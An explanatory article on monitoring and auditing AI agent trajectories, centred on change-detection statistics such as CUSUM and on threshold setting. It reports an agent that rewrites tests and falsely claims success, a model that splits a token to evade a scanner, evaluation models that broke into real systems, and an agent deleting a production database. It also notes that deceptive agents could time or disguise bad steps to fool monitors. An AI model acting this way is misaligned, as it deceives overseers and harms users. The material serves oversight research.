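# Real-time monitoring and retrospective audit of AI agent trajectories

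## Agent runs and the points at which they can be judged

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out a task by taking a series of actions with tools, such as running commands or editing files. An agent can work unsupervised for hours and go wrong at any point, so a person or program has to check what it does. Live monitoring scores the work while it is under way, early enough for someone to intervene. A retrospective audit reviews the work after it has ended, usually when the outcome is known. *Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (2026) makes much the same distinction and adds that an independent party may carry out the audit.

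Judging an agent's run before it ends means relying on partial evidence, while waiting until the end provides the whole record but may leave damage to repair. Most people who use agents do some of each. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers who use coding agents at work and found four kinds of oversight: setting limits before the agent starts, planning the work with it, watching it live, and reviewing the result. Twelve of the 17 worked at the researchers' own company, so the interviews are better evidence that these habits exist than of how common they are.

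### A run of 40 steps

A run is one attempt by an agent at one task, from first step to last. A step is one action plus whatever came back from it, such as a file's contents, an error message or a web page. The ordered record of all the steps is the trajectory, and the part recorded so far in an unfinished run is a prefix. *PrefixGuard* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026), which presents a system for predicting agent failures, writes a step as *c*ₜ = (*a*ₜ, *o*ₜ), an action and an observation. The prefix at step *t* is the task followed by *c*₁ to *c*ₜ. A live monitor has only that prefix, without any later steps or a verdict.

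In an invented run of 40 steps, a small company asks an agent to fix its invoicing program, which puts next month's date on invoices issued late on the last day of the month. The agent does good work for the first 20 steps. It reads the code, reproduces the bug, opens the wrong file at step 8, backs out at step 10, and by step 20 has narrowed the search to the date-handling code. The cause is a time-zone conversion, but at step 21 the agent settles on an error in the month-end calculation and edits that calculation instead. At step 24 a test that used to pass fails. The agent patches around the failure, breaks something else, patches that, and continues this way until step 34, when it rewrites two of the tests so that they pass. At step 40 it reports that the bug is gone. The company then runs its own acceptance tests, which the agent could not access, and they fail.

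The invoicing run's forty steps are a realistic length, if anything a little short. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (Shen, Tang et al., 2026) reports an average of 61.2 steps per run for a coding agent working on 150 real software bugs. The long stretch of trouble after step 20 is less typical. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026) examines 771 failed runs from another group's collection and finds that 61% ended within three steps of going wrong, which leaves a live monitor far less time than the invoicing run does.

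### Four moments of judgement

The earliest point at which an overseer can judge an action is before it takes effect, when everything it would do can still be prevented. At step 21, the overseer can see the previous 20 steps and the agent's proposed edit, but not the edit's result. A blocking check requires a person or another model to approve the action before it goes ahead. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, described such a check in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The check is a classifier that blocks the tool call, ends the task and alerts a human when it flags an attempt to break out of a testing environment.

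A single action carries little information. The edit at step 21 looks like any other edit. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a worse case. After a scanner blocked an internal model's action because it contained an authentication token, the model split the token in two, disguised the pieces, and reassembled them at runtime, so that the complete token never appeared in one place. Each step could pass by itself, though nobody would have approved the whole sequence.

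During the run, the overseer also sees the results of the agent's actions. One failing test at step 24 is weak evidence of a problem, since healthy runs often produce failing tests. Several rounds of patching and breaking are stronger evidence, and live alarms add up such evidence from step to step, classically with CUSUM (cumulative sum). If an alarm stops the run at step 27, it avoids 13 further steps and prevents the rewriting of the tests, but someone still has to roll back the edits already made. OpenAI's newer monitor reads the whole trajectory so far and can pause the session for the user to review. If the alarm was false, the user can let the model continue, so a false alarm does fairly little harm because it interrupts the run without losing the work.

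Minutes after the run ends, the overseer has all 40 steps, the final state of the files and the acceptance tests. The overseer can now see that the agent could report success because it had rewritten tests at step 34. The company can still refuse the change, withdraw a password or restore a file, but it cannot take back an email already sent to a customer. Huang and colleagues compare the finished record to an aircraft's black box and the live monitor to a cockpit alarm. In one of their failed runs, the verdict came at step 20, while their monitor had first raised an alert at step 13. A verdict can also miss violations. Among 265 retail customer-service runs that a benchmark had scored as successes, they found 21 that broke the task's rules.

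Judging a run weeks later mostly adds knowledge of its consequences, other runs to compare it with, and time for experiments. In July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own cybersecurity evaluation runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports six runs, the earliest from April, in which Claude models broke into the real systems of three organisations. Anthropic had reached two of the three by the time it published, and neither had noticed the intrusion. In one incident, a malicious software package was public for about an hour and 15 real systems ran it. The audit came too late to prevent this, but Anthropic could still stop its cybersecurity evaluations, which it did on the first day of the review, warn the victims, and repair the faulty set-up that had left internet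 access open. It also wrote that real-time monitoring of the logs would have helped to surface the problem sooner. The runs took roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, so there was time for such monitoring.

Anthropic had to extend its late review in August, when it found a fourth incident, dating from January, in transcripts that its first search had missed. It widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. It also revised its view of the first three incidents. In July it had called them closer to operational failures than to failures of the models, largely because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. By September it had restarted the models from points inside the transcripts with the evidence altered, and had examined their internal activity. It concluded that the models' reasoning was biased towards carrying on and that they had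 acted recklessly. The July reviewers already had the complete trajectories, so the revised view came from the experiments, which take time to run.

### Three ways in which harm arrives

Which of these moments matters most depends on how the harm arrives.

An agent can do harm in a single step. On April 24, 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database and backups of PocketOS, a small software company, with one call to the company's cloud provider. The deletion took nine seconds, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. A monitor that scores each step after it runs would have raised an alarm when the data was already gone. Only a check before the call could have prevented the deletion. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* lists deletions, payments and sent messages as irreversible actions, which most need reliable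 real-time controls.

Railway, the cloud provider in the PocketOS case, later recovered the data. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) quotes Railway's explanation that a deletion made through its web dashboard could be undone for 48 hours, while the same deletion made through its programming interface, which the agent used, was immediate and final. Railway has since given both routes the 48-hour window, so a review an hour after the run would now be enough to save the database. Whether an action is irreversible therefore depends a good deal on the system around the agent, and adding an undo can be as effective as a very good monitor.

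Other harm builds up step by step, as in the invoicing run. Dubey's examples are loops, tool errors that cause further errors, and drift away from the goal. No single step is a disaster, the evidence grows along with the damage, and stopping at step 27 is plainly better than stopping at step 40. Live monitoring helps most with this kind of harm, provided the run continues long enough after the mistake.

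Some harm shows only in the outcome or across many runs. If the agent had made one wrong edit at step 21, broken no tests, and finished normally, the prefix would have contained almost nothing to raise an alarm about. Six bad runs among 141,006 are a similar problem on a larger scale. *Write Once, Check Many* (2026) deals with another case, in which an organisation wants to check stored trajectories against policies it wrote after the runs had ended. It also cites earlier work on violations of workflow-level policies that checks on single steps can miss.

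### Counting delays and mistakes

Onset is the step at which a run starts to go wrong, which is step 21 in the invoicing run. Detection delay is the number of steps from onset to alarm, so an alarm at step 27 has a delay of six steps. Lead is the number of steps from the first alarm to the end of a failing run, here 13. A longer lead does not always mean better detection. An alarm at step 12 would have had a lead of 28 steps, even though nothing had gone wrong by then.

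The other measures need a batch of runs. For example, a batch of 100 runs might contain 20 failures, and a monitor might raise an alarm on 15 of them and on 8 of the 80 healthy runs. Its false alarm rate, the share of healthy runs that set off an alarm, is 8 in 80, or 10%. Its miss rate, the share of failures that set off no alarm, is 5 in 20, or 25%. Its precision, the share of alarms that point to a failure, is 15 in 23, or about 65%. Precision depends heavily on how common failure is. If only 20 of 1,000 runs failed, the same monitor would raise 15 correct alarms and 98 false ones, a precision of about 13%.

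All of this takes for granted that someone can say where the onset is, which turns out to be hard. Dubey treats it as the step after which the statistical pattern of the run shifts and the run ends in failure. *Monitoring Web Agents Without Internal Signals* (2026) uses the first critical error that the agent never corrects, a definition that rightly ignores the wrong file at step 8. Shen and colleagues measured it. They restarted coding agents many times from intermediate points of their own failed runs and counted how often the agents still succeeded. This separates four things that people tend to lump together:

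- the onset, where the chance of success first detectably falls
- the decisive step, where it falls furthest
- the point of no return, after which it stays very low (below 15%, at the confidence level they chose)
- the first symptom, such as a failing test after the agent's first edit.

In the invoicing run, the first two probably both occur at step 21, and the symptom appears at step 24. The point of no return might be as late as step 34, because the agent could still have backed out until then.

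Readers of transcripts are bad at finding the decisive step in a failed run. Shen and colleagues had four leading AI models mark the first mistake in 47 failed runs of one agent, and only 7 of 188 answers named the decisive step. Two of the models, both versions of GPT-6, gave nearly identical answers, but every other pair agreed on the step in at most 21 of 57 runs, which included ten successful runs mixed in as decoys. The researchers tested 95 of the marked steps and found no drop in the chance of success at 64 of them. Some of those tests used only 16 restarts on each side of the step, which could easily hide a small drop but is unlikely to hide a collapse. A published detection delay therefore can't be more reliable than the method used to identify when the problem began.

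Later steps help show when a run went wrong. At step 24 the failing test might be a temporary problem, but by step 40 it is clear that the run went wrong with the edit at step 21. Statisticians call it filtering when they estimate the state at a step using only the evidence up to that step, which is all a live monitor can do. An audit can also use evidence from later steps, which is called smoothing.

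### Kinds of evidence

The plainest evidence is the agent's actions and tool results, which include the commands it ran, the files it changed, and the errors that came back. Written reasoning is the text a model produces while working out what to do next. It often reveals a plan before the agent acts on it, but it can also mislead. Anthropic tested monitors that read this text and found that they would have missed its most worrying incident, because the model kept writing that its surroundings were simulated. Internal activations are the numbers the model's network computes as it runs. Dubey grants that they are better evidence than outward signs, but only someone who has the model's weights can read them.

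Fixed rules and judge models can both turn that raw material into a verdict. A fixed rule is a programmed test with a definite answer, such as a check for whether the agent has edited a test file. That check would have caught step 34 of the invoicing run with little computation. A judge model is a second model that reads the record and gives an opinion. It can catch problems that no rule-writer foresaw, but each check requires a model call.

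Dubey compared a judge model with a lightweight statistical monitor of the agent's outward behaviour. The judge caught every case in which the agent drifted from its goal, but only 18% of the cases in which corrupted material had entered the agent's context. The statistical monitor caught all of the corrupted cases. The judge's figures come from only 161 prompts, so the exact percentages may not hold elsewhere. Still, the gap on corrupted material is wide enough that running both looks better than choosing one.

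## How a live alarm gathers evidence step by step

A fixed rule or a judge model can score every step of a run, but a single score, such as the one for the edit at step 21 of the invoicing run or the failing test at step 24, is seldom enough to justify an alarm. A live alarm therefore has to add up weak evidence as it arrives and check at every step whether the total is enough. Statisticians have studied this problem, called change detection, since the 1920s. They began with factories, where an inspector measures items from a production line and wants to know quickly when the machine has gone out of adjustment. The theory is harder to apply to agents, mostly because they are messier than production lines.

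### Two distributions and a stopping time

In the simplest version of the problem, the monitor gets one number per step, *x*₁, *x*₂ and so on. The numbers follow a distribution *f*₀ before onset and another, *f*₁, from onset onward. The time of onset is unknown, and in a healthy run it never comes. The alarm is a stopping time, which means that the decision to raise it at step *t* can depend only on *x*₁ to *x*ₜ. A rule that always raises the alarm at the step where the trouble began is not a stopping time, because following it requires hindsight.

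The aim is to detect a change as soon as possible while keeping false alarms within a limit (Veeravalli and Banerjee, 2012, *Quickest Change Detection*). The limit is usually set on the average run length to false alarm, γ, which is the mean number of healthy steps before a false alarm. An alarm with a larger γ raises fewer false alarms but takes longer to detect a real change.

Suppose the company in the invoicing example has a monitor that scores how odd each step looks. Scores of healthy steps follow N(0,1), the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. From the onset of the failure, scores follow N(1,1), the same curve moved up by 1. The curves overlap so much that about 31% of failing steps score below 0.5, the midpoint between the two means, and look more like healthy steps than failing ones.

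The oldest alarm rule, Walter Shewhart's control chart, goes off the first time a single score passes a limit. To hold false alarms to one in about 940 healthy steps, the company would have to set the limit at 3.07, and only about one failing step in 52 scores that high. The alarm would therefore take an average of 52 steps to go off after the failure begins, which is too long for a run with only 20 steps left. Shewhart's chart uses only the latest score. In 1954 the statistician E. S. Page proposed adding up the past evidence instead.

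### CUSUM

Page's method, CUSUM, measures the evidence from each score *x* by the log-likelihood ratio, log(*f*₁(*x*)/*f*₀(*x*)). This is the natural logarithm of how many times more probable the score is in a failing run than in a healthy one. For the two bell curves it simplifies to *x* − 0.5, so a score of 2.1 adds 1.6 to the evidence for failure and a score of 0 subtracts 0.5.

If onset could only have happened at step *k*, the evidence for failure by step *t* would be the sum of these terms from *k* to *t*. Nobody knows *k*, so CUSUM uses whichever *k* makes the sum largest. It also allows an empty sum, worth zero, for the possibility that nothing has gone wrong yet. A new step adds the same term to every one of the sums, so the largest stays the largest unless it falls below zero, where the empty sum replaces it. The whole search therefore reduces to one line:

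*W*ₜ = max(0, *W*ₜ₋₁ + log(*f*₁(*x*ₜ)/*f*₀(*x*ₜ))), starting from *W*₀ = 0

The alarm goes off when *W* reaches a threshold *h*. The monitor has to store only one number. In *Sequential change-point detection*, Wang and Xie (2022) say this is probably why CUSUM is so popular in practice.

The excerpts below from the invoicing run use invented scores and *h* = 4. *W* is zero after step 7 and again after step 20.

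| Step | What the agent does | Score *x* | *x* − 0.5 | *W* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | opens the wrong file | 1.4 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 9 | reads on in it | 0.9 | 0.4 | 1.3 |
| 10 | backs out | −0.6 | −1.1 | 0.2 |
| 11 | returns to the right file | −0.3 | −0.8 | 0 |
| 21 | edits the month-end calculation | 0.3 | −0.2 | 0 |
| 22 | extends the edit | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 23 | starts the tests | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
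| 24 | gets a failing test | 2.1 | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| 25 | patches around the failure | 1.0 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| 26 | runs the tests again | 0.7 | 0.2 | 2.7 |
| 27 | breaks something else | 1.9 | 1.4 | 4.1 |

The alarm goes off at step 27. The wrong file at step 8 raised *W* for a while, but *W* fell again when the agent recovered. The failing test took *W* only halfway to the threshold, and several mediocre scores made up the rest.

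The floor at zero stops good behaviour early in a run from delaying a later alarm. A healthy step lowers the total by 0.5 on average, so without the floor, 20 healthy steps would leave it at about −10. After the onset at step 21, it would climb by about 0.5 a step and only get back to zero as the run ended at step 40. With the floor, the total is never further than *h* from an alarm, however long the agent has behaved well. The last zero also gives a rough estimate of the onset. In the table, *W* leaves zero for good at step 22, one step after the real onset.

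### What the threshold buys

Raising *h* makes false alarms exponentially rarer, while the delay before a real alarm grows only in proportion to *h*. Wang and Xie explain why by dividing the running total into a series of attempts to reach the threshold. Each attempt starts from zero and ends when the total either reaches *h* or falls below zero, in which case the next attempt begins. In a healthy run, the likelihood ratio *f*₁/*f*₀ averages exactly 1 at every step, so an attempt succeeds with probability at most e⁻ʰ. A false alarm therefore takes at least eʰ attempts on average, and γ is at least eʰ steps. In a failing run, the total rises on average by the information per step, *D*, also known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0.5 for the two bell curves. It reaches the threshold after roughly *h*/*D* steps.

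The bound eʰ is loose, and a formula by the statistician David Siegmund comes much closer. Chen, Yang and Yao (2018), in *A new multivariate CUSUM chart using principal components*, set it out for bell curves. With *u* = *h* + 1.166, where the 1.166 allows for the total moving in jumps that overshoot its boundaries, the formula for this example becomes:

γ ≈ 2(eᵘ − *u* − 1)

steps from onset to alarm ≈ 2(e⁻ᵘ + *u* − 1)

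At *h* = 4 this gives a γ of about 340 steps and a delay of about 8. At *h* = 5 it gives a γ of about 940 and a delay of about 10. These delays include the onset step, so they are one step longer than delays counted from onset to alarm. The alarm at step 27 used seven steps of evidence, slightly fewer than the average of 8.3. The next section calculates what a γ of 340 means for a run that ends after 40 steps.

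A simpler law, delay ≈ log γ / *D*, gives quick estimates. The statistician Tze Leung Lai proved that no alarm rule can do better than this when γ is very large, and CUSUM achieves it. At ordinary values of γ the law is not very accurate. For a γ of 940 it gives 13.7 steps, where Siegmund's formula gives 10.3, and for a γ of 340 it gives 11.6 against 8.3. CUSUM's delay can be shorter than the law's estimate because the law leaves out a constant, about 3.3 steps in both cases here, which is negligible only when the delays are long. The law is therefore more useful for estimating how the delay changes than for estimating the delay itself.

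By the law, doubling γ adds log 2 / *D* to the delay, or about 1.4 steps. Moustakides, Polunchenko and Tartakovsky (2009), in *Numerical Comparison of CUSUM and Shiryaev-Roberts Procedures for Detecting Changes in Distributions*, numerically solved the exact equations for the same pair of bell curves. Their delay rises from 8.89 steps at a γ of 500 to 10.25 at 1,000, a difference of 1.36. At a γ of 10,000, it is still only 14.83. Raising γ to make false alarms rarer therefore adds only a few steps of delay, which is a small drawback as long as the run has steps to spare. How many false alarms to accept depends on their consequences, which are covered in the later discussion of dividing review between live checks and audits.

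Better evidence shortens the delay without the extra false alarms that a lower threshold causes. A second score as informative as the first, and independent of it, would double *D* to 1. Siegmund's formula then gives a delay of 5.9 steps at a γ of 940, down from 10.3. The company could get the same delay from the first score alone only by lowering the threshold until γ was about 90, which would cause roughly ten times as many false alarms.

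By the same arithmetic, weaker evidence delays the alarm. For bell curves, *D* is half the square of the shift in the mean, so reducing the shift from 1 to 0.5 cuts *D* from 0.5 to 0.125. The exact delay at a γ of 1,000 is then 30.6 steps, and the agent in the invoicing run would usually finish before the alarm fired. If failing steps score just like healthy ones, *D* is zero and no threshold helps.

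### Other rules and what they optimise

CUSUM is the best rule for one definition of a short delay. Other definitions lead to other rules, and the choice between them depends on what one is willing to assume about the onset.

Albert Shiryaev's rule, from the 1960s, assumes the most. It treats the onset as random, with a known probability ρ of occurring at each step if it has not already occurred. The monitor tracks the probability *p* that the run has already gone wrong. At each step it first raises *p* to *q* = *p* + (1 − *p*)ρ, to allow for a new onset, and then uses Bayes' rule to account for the new score *x*. The updated probability is *qL*/(*qL* + 1 − *q*), where *L* is the likelihood ratio *f*₁(*x*)/*f*₀(*x*). If ρ is 0.01 and *p* is 20%, a score of 2.1 raises *p* to about 57%. The alarm goes off when *p* reaches a set level. Shiryaev proved that this rule minimises the average delay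 for a given probability that the alarm comes before the onset.

Veeravalli and Banerjee simulated this rule on N(0,1) and N(1,1) with ρ = 0.01. With the alarm threshold at 90%, the alarm came before the onset 5.9% of the time and had an average delay of 8.9 steps. At 99%, it came before the onset 0.6% of the time and the average delay was 13.9 steps.

A probability threshold is much easier to explain to whoever has to act on the alarm than a value of *h*, but someone has to supply ρ. A company whose past runs fail 20% of the time over 40 steps could set ρ at about 0.0056, assuming failures are equally likely to start at any step, which is doubtful. A wrong ρ has a limited effect on the delay, because the prior adds only |log(1 − ρ)| to *D* in the delay law, which is 0.01 on top of 0.5 for the simulated case.

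A monitor can also use Shiryaev's probability to decide which steps to skip. In a variant that Veeravalli and Banerjee describe, the monitor observes a step only when *p* is above a second, lower level. Otherwise it raises *p* using ρ alone until *p* passes that level. In their Gaussian examples, this more than halved the number of observations before onset and kept the delay within 10% of the full rule's. This variant is attractive for a monitor that would otherwise pay for a judge model's opinion at every step.

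Gary Lorden's 1971 criterion needs no prior. It takes the worst-case average delay over all possible onsets and everything that could have happened before the onset. For CUSUM, the worst case is when *W* is at zero at the onset, as it was at step 21. Siegmund's delays start from zero, so they are already worst-case averages. Lorden proved CUSUM optimal in the limit of large γ. In 1986 George Moustakides proved it exactly optimal at every γ, so no other rule with the same γ has a shorter worst-case delay.

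Veeravalli and Banerjee call Lorden's criterion somewhat pessimistic, and it is for a factory machine, which does not choose when to fail. They also report a later result by Moustakides, which shows that the criterion is right against an adversary who watches the same observations as the monitor and picks the worst moment for the change. An agent that is trying to deceive its overseer might do this. However, the optimality covers only the timing of the change. It takes *f*₁ as given, and a deceptive agent could also choose how its bad steps look.

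The Shiryaev–Roberts rule is what Shiryaev's becomes as ρ shrinks towards zero. Where CUSUM takes the most incriminating onset, this rule adds up the likelihood ratios for all possible onsets, with the recursion *R*ₜ = (1 + *R*ₜ₋₁)*L*ₜ. It is optimal for a change that comes very late, after the monitor has run for a long time and restarted after many false alarms. Moustakides and colleagues compared it with CUSUM at a γ of 1,000:

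| Shift in mean | *D* | CUSUM, onset at start | Shiryaev–Roberts, onset at start | CUSUM, distant onset | Shiryaev–Roberts, distant onset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 10.25 | 11.14 | 9.79 | 9.64 |
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 30.58 | 34.13 | 27.96 | 27.35 |
| 0.1 | 0.005 | 242.97 | 298.5 | 206.4 | 193.5 |

Each rule is quickest under the conditions it was designed for, but the margin is small for changes large enough to catch within an agent's run. In the invoicing example it is less than one step either way. Halme and Koivunen (2026), in *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection*, simulated onsets at many different times with a shift of 0.5. Every rule was slowest when the change came at the first step, and CUSUM had the shortest delay there. Shiryaev's rule and Shiryaev–Roberts were quicker than CUSUM for many later onsets. An agent monitor that restarts with every run is closer to the early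 case, which slightly favours CUSUM. A week of work on a monitor is better used to raise *D* than to choose between these rules.

All these criteria treat each step of delay as equally bad, which may be wrong for an agent that keeps building on its own mistakes. Halme and Koivunen describe a result by Vincent Poor for damage that multiplies by a factor β with each step. The best rule is then CUSUM with a small constant, log β, added to the total at every step. The constant also raises the total in healthy runs, so the threshold must be higher to keep the same γ.

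### Where agents break the assumptions

*Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026) proposes monitoring language models in this way. It treats a deployed model's work as a series of interactions, each consisting of a prompt, a response and any feedback. Each interaction gets a score for a property such as reliability or safety, and a CUSUM-type alarm checks the scores for a lasting change. Xie would base the monitoring on the observable record and use the model's internal activity only as an optional refinement. The article is a position piece without experiments, and it mainly addresses abrupt shifts in the behaviour of a whole deployment, such as a model update that alters when the system refuses requests. The same mathematics applies within a single run, but there is much less data. Dubey has already applied CUSUM to single runs, and the results are described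 later with the other tests on real agents.

As Xie stresses, the steps depend on one another. Even in a healthy run, an error is more likely right after another error, because debugging produces errors in clusters. A CUSUM that treats each error as independent evidence counts the same problem several times. If neighbouring scores in the invoicing example had a correlation of 0.5, a threshold of 5 would give a false alarm after well under 100 healthy steps on average, rather than the 940 calculated for independent steps.

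The standard fix is to replace the two distributions with conditional ones, so that each step adds only evidence that the earlier steps did not already provide. Lai proved that CUSUM then still guarantees that γ is at least eʰ. The delay law also still holds, with *D* replaced by the long-run average of the conditional log-likelihood ratio. That average can be much smaller than *D*. If the correlation between adjacent steps is 0.5 and halves with each additional step between them, the average is a third of the original *D*, and the delay given by the law is three times as long. No other rule could recover the information lost to the correlation.

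The monitor may also need the whole history to compute the conditional distributions, which for a language model agent are available only as estimates from past runs. Lai's result is about the long run, and 20 steps after onset may be too few for the average to settle.

An even more obvious gap is that nobody knows *f*₁. The company may have thousands of healthy runs from which to estimate *f*₀, but the next failure need not resemble earlier ones. CUSUM tolerates some error here. A CUSUM built for a shift of 1 with *h* = 5 takes about 38 steps to catch a shift of 0.5, by the formula in Chen and colleagues, while the best possible delay at a similar γ is about 31. The opposite mistake adds less delay. A CUSUM built for a shift of 0.5 takes about 12 steps to catch a shift of 1, compared with 10 for one built for that shift. This is a good reason to design an alarm around the weakest failure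 worth catching. Veeravalli and Banerjee describe a more general version, which builds the rule for the least favourable pair of distributions, and report that at moderate false alarm rates it can clearly beat methods that estimate *f*₁ during the run.

The best known of those learning methods is the generalised likelihood ratio. At every step it searches all possible onsets and all the failing distributions in some family for the pair that fits best. For large γ its delay follows the same law as if *f*₁ had been known all along, and the extra delay from learning *f*₁ is in the terms the law leaves out. Halme and Koivunen give a lower limit on the delay of any rule when *f*₁ has *K* unknown parameters, which replaces log γ with log γ + (*K*/2) log log γ. At a γ of 1,000 and a *D* of 0.5, one unknown parameter adds about 2 steps and ten add about 19, which is nearly all that remains of the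 invoicing run after onset. These numbers are only indicative because the limit includes an unknown constant, but they are a reason not to give a monitor of short runs too many parameters to learn.

Wang and Xie worry more about the amount of computation this search takes, which grows with the length of the record. They discuss ways to limit the search to a window of recent steps, which should be at least log γ / *D* steps long for the smallest *D* of interest. For a γ of 1,000 and a *D* of 0.125, that is about 55 steps, longer than the whole invoicing run. An agent's run of 40 steps is short enough for the monitor to search all of it. Windows start to matter for runs of many hundreds of steps, or for an endless stream like Xie's.

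An agent can fail in several ways, such as looping, piling up tool errors or drifting from its goal, and each affects different scores. If someone can list the failures in advance, the monitor can run a separate CUSUM for each and raise the alarm when any of them reaches its threshold. Running more CUSUMs creates more chances of a false alarm, so the thresholds have to rise. Halme and Koivunen show how to divide the increase. Each kind of failure gets a weight *p*, with the weights adding up to 1, and its threshold rises by log(1/*p*). With *D* at 0.5, ten equally weighted failures each take about 4.6 extra steps to detect. A failure with a weight of 0.5 takes 1.4 extra steps, and one with a weight of 0.01 takes 9.2. The extra delay does not grow with γ, so this method covers foreseeable failures with fairly little added delay, and common or dangerous ones can have lower thresholds.

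A monitor may also track many scores when it is unclear which of them a failure will change. Halme and Koivunen simulated 100 streams of numbers with the same total information in each test. Methods that discount weak signals did best when only one stream changed. As more streams changed, a method that pools weak signals across all of them became more competitive. It therefore helps to know whether failures tend to affect one score or many.

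All of this still assumes that *f*₀ is known, but a new type of task or a new model version can change what healthy steps look like. *E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2022) also drops that assumption. Its method starts from a loose description of healthy behaviour, for example that scores lie between 0 and 1 and that a healthy step averages at most 0.2 given everything before it. An e-detector is a running total *M* that is never negative and whose average at any stopping time τ is at most the average of τ, under every distribution that fits the description. If the alarm goes off when *M* reaches 1,000, then *M* averages at least 1,000 at the alarm, so the average number of healthy steps before a false alarm is also at least 1,000. The steps don't have to be independent or follow a known bell curve. An average of several e-detectors is also an e-detector, so the method can cover many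 possible failures at once.

Shin and colleagues tested the alarm on eight seasons of scores by the Cleveland Cavaliers, a basketball team that improved sharply after LeBron James returned in 2014. They assumed only that no game's points difference exceeds 80 and that the average difference was −1 or lower while the team was weak. With γ set at 1,000 games, the alarm went off during the 2014–15 season.

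The method's generality can make it slower to detect a failure. Where *f*₀ and *f*₁ are known and the steps are independent, Moustakides's theorem implies that no e-detector can have a shorter worst-case delay than CUSUM at the same γ. In other settings, Shin and colleagues can bound the delay only in special cases, mainly where extreme scores are very rare. For an agent's scores in general, the false alarm guarantee holds as long as the description of healthy steps is right, but there is no similar guarantee on how soon a real failure will set off the alarm.

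## Setting the alarm threshold for runs of limited length

Setting a threshold by γ, the mean number of healthy steps before a false alarm, makes sense for a production line that operates continuously. But an agent's run may end after 40 or 400 steps, and a company may start thousands of runs a week. The people who respond to the alarms need to know three things that γ alone doesn't determine: how many healthy runs will trigger an alarm, how many alarms will be real, and how many failures will be over before any alarm sounds.

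### From γ to a chance per run

Because CUSUM's total keeps returning to zero in a healthy run, the chance of a false alarm is nearly the same at every step, about 1/γ. The chance of a false alarm somewhere in a run of *T* healthy steps is about:

1 − exp(−*T*/γ)

In *Asymptotic Exponentiality of the Distribution of First Exit Times*, Pollak and Tartakovsky (2007) show that the time to a false alarm approaches this exponential pattern as the threshold rises. They also simulated CUSUM 100,000 times at each of several thresholds and found a very good fit once γ reached about 120. The formula slightly overstates the risk in a short run because CUSUM starts at zero and needs a few steps to climb.

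In the invoicing example, a threshold of 4 gave a γ of about 340, so about 11% of healthy 40-step runs would set off a false alarm. A threshold of 5 gave a γ of about 940, which lowers the false alarm rate to 4.2%. At the same threshold, 35% of healthy 400-step runs would set off a false alarm.

For a small target α, γ should be about *T*/α. Limiting the chance of a false alarm to 1% over 40 steps requires a γ of about 4,000, which means a threshold of 6.4 and an average delay of 13 steps instead of 10. Over 400 steps, the same limit requires a γ of about 40,000 and gives an average delay of nearly 18 steps.

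Huang and Veeravalli (2025), in *Finite-Horizon Quickest Change Detection Balancing Latency with False Alarm Probability*, base their theory on the chance of a false alarm per run. With a fixed threshold, that chance approaches 100% as runs get longer, so they raise the threshold with the logarithm of the step number. This keeps the chance below a chosen level however long the run lasts, but it is very cautious for short runs. At the 5% level, their threshold exceeds 9 by step 40, while a fixed threshold of about 4.8 would be enough for a run known to end there. A company that caps its runs at a known number of steps is better off with the fixed threshold.

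A low false alarm rate per step can still make a false alarm likely over a whole run. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, calculates that if each opportunity for an alarm has an independent 5% chance of a false one, the chance of at least one is 40% over ten opportunities and 64% over twenty. Over 40 steps it would be 87%. Neighbouring steps tend to have similar scores, which usually makes the real figure lower, but it can't be calculated from the rate per step alone.

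### When failures are rare

When failures are rare, most alarms can be false even at a 4.2% false alarm rate. Suppose a company has 10,000 runs of 40 steps, 1% of them fail, and the monitor catches 80% of the failures. The monitor raises 80 true alarms and about 416 false ones (4.2% of the 9,900 healthy runs), so its precision is 80 in 496, or 16%. If only 0.1% of runs fail, it raises 8 true alarms and about 420 false ones, and its precision is about 2%.

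Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but delays real ones. For half the alarms to be real at a 1% failure rate, the monitor could raise false alarms on only 0.8% of healthy runs. That requires a γ of about 4,900, which gives an average delay of about 14 steps. At a 0.1% failure rate, the same precision requires a γ of about 50,000. The average delay is then 18 steps, which would put the alarm two steps before the end of the invoicing run. Many failures would finish before the alarm, so the monitor would catch fewer than 80% of them. Precise alarms for very rare failures need better evidence per step, because a higher threshold leaves less time to intervene.

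Low precision matters less when an alarm only pauses a run than when each alarm takes an hour to investigate. The calculation also needs the true failure rate, which a company usually has to estimate by auditing runs that raised no alarm.

### Taking the threshold from past runs

The formulas so far assume independent steps and a known distribution of healthy scores. A simpler procedure needs neither. The company lets the monitor score a set of healthy runs from start to finish and records the highest value in each. A run sets off an alarm exactly when its highest value passes the threshold, so if 5% of these maxima are above some level, a threshold at that level would have raised false alarms on 5% of the runs.

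Each maximum already reflects the length of its run and any correlation between its steps. The method works for a CUSUM total, a judge model's score, or a rule that raises an alarm the first time a score crosses a fixed threshold, as in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026).

The split-conformal rule sets the threshold at the *k*th smallest of the maxima from *n* healthy runs, where *k* is (*n* + 1)(1 − α) rounded up and α is the false alarm budget. With 99 runs and a budget of 5%, the threshold is the 95th smallest maximum, and the alarm goes off only above it. If *k* is larger than *n*, there are too few runs for the budget and the monitor can never raise an alarm. A 1% budget therefore needs at least 99 healthy runs.

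The rule works because, if the next healthy run comes from the same source as the other 99, its maximum is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. The run sets off an alarm only if its maximum lands in the top five, which happens at most 5% of the time. Huang and colleagues set PrefixGuard's threshold this way. *DreamGuard* (2026), which describes a safety monitor for agents, uses the rule to set two thresholds, one for putting an action on hold and another, with a stricter budget, for blocking it.

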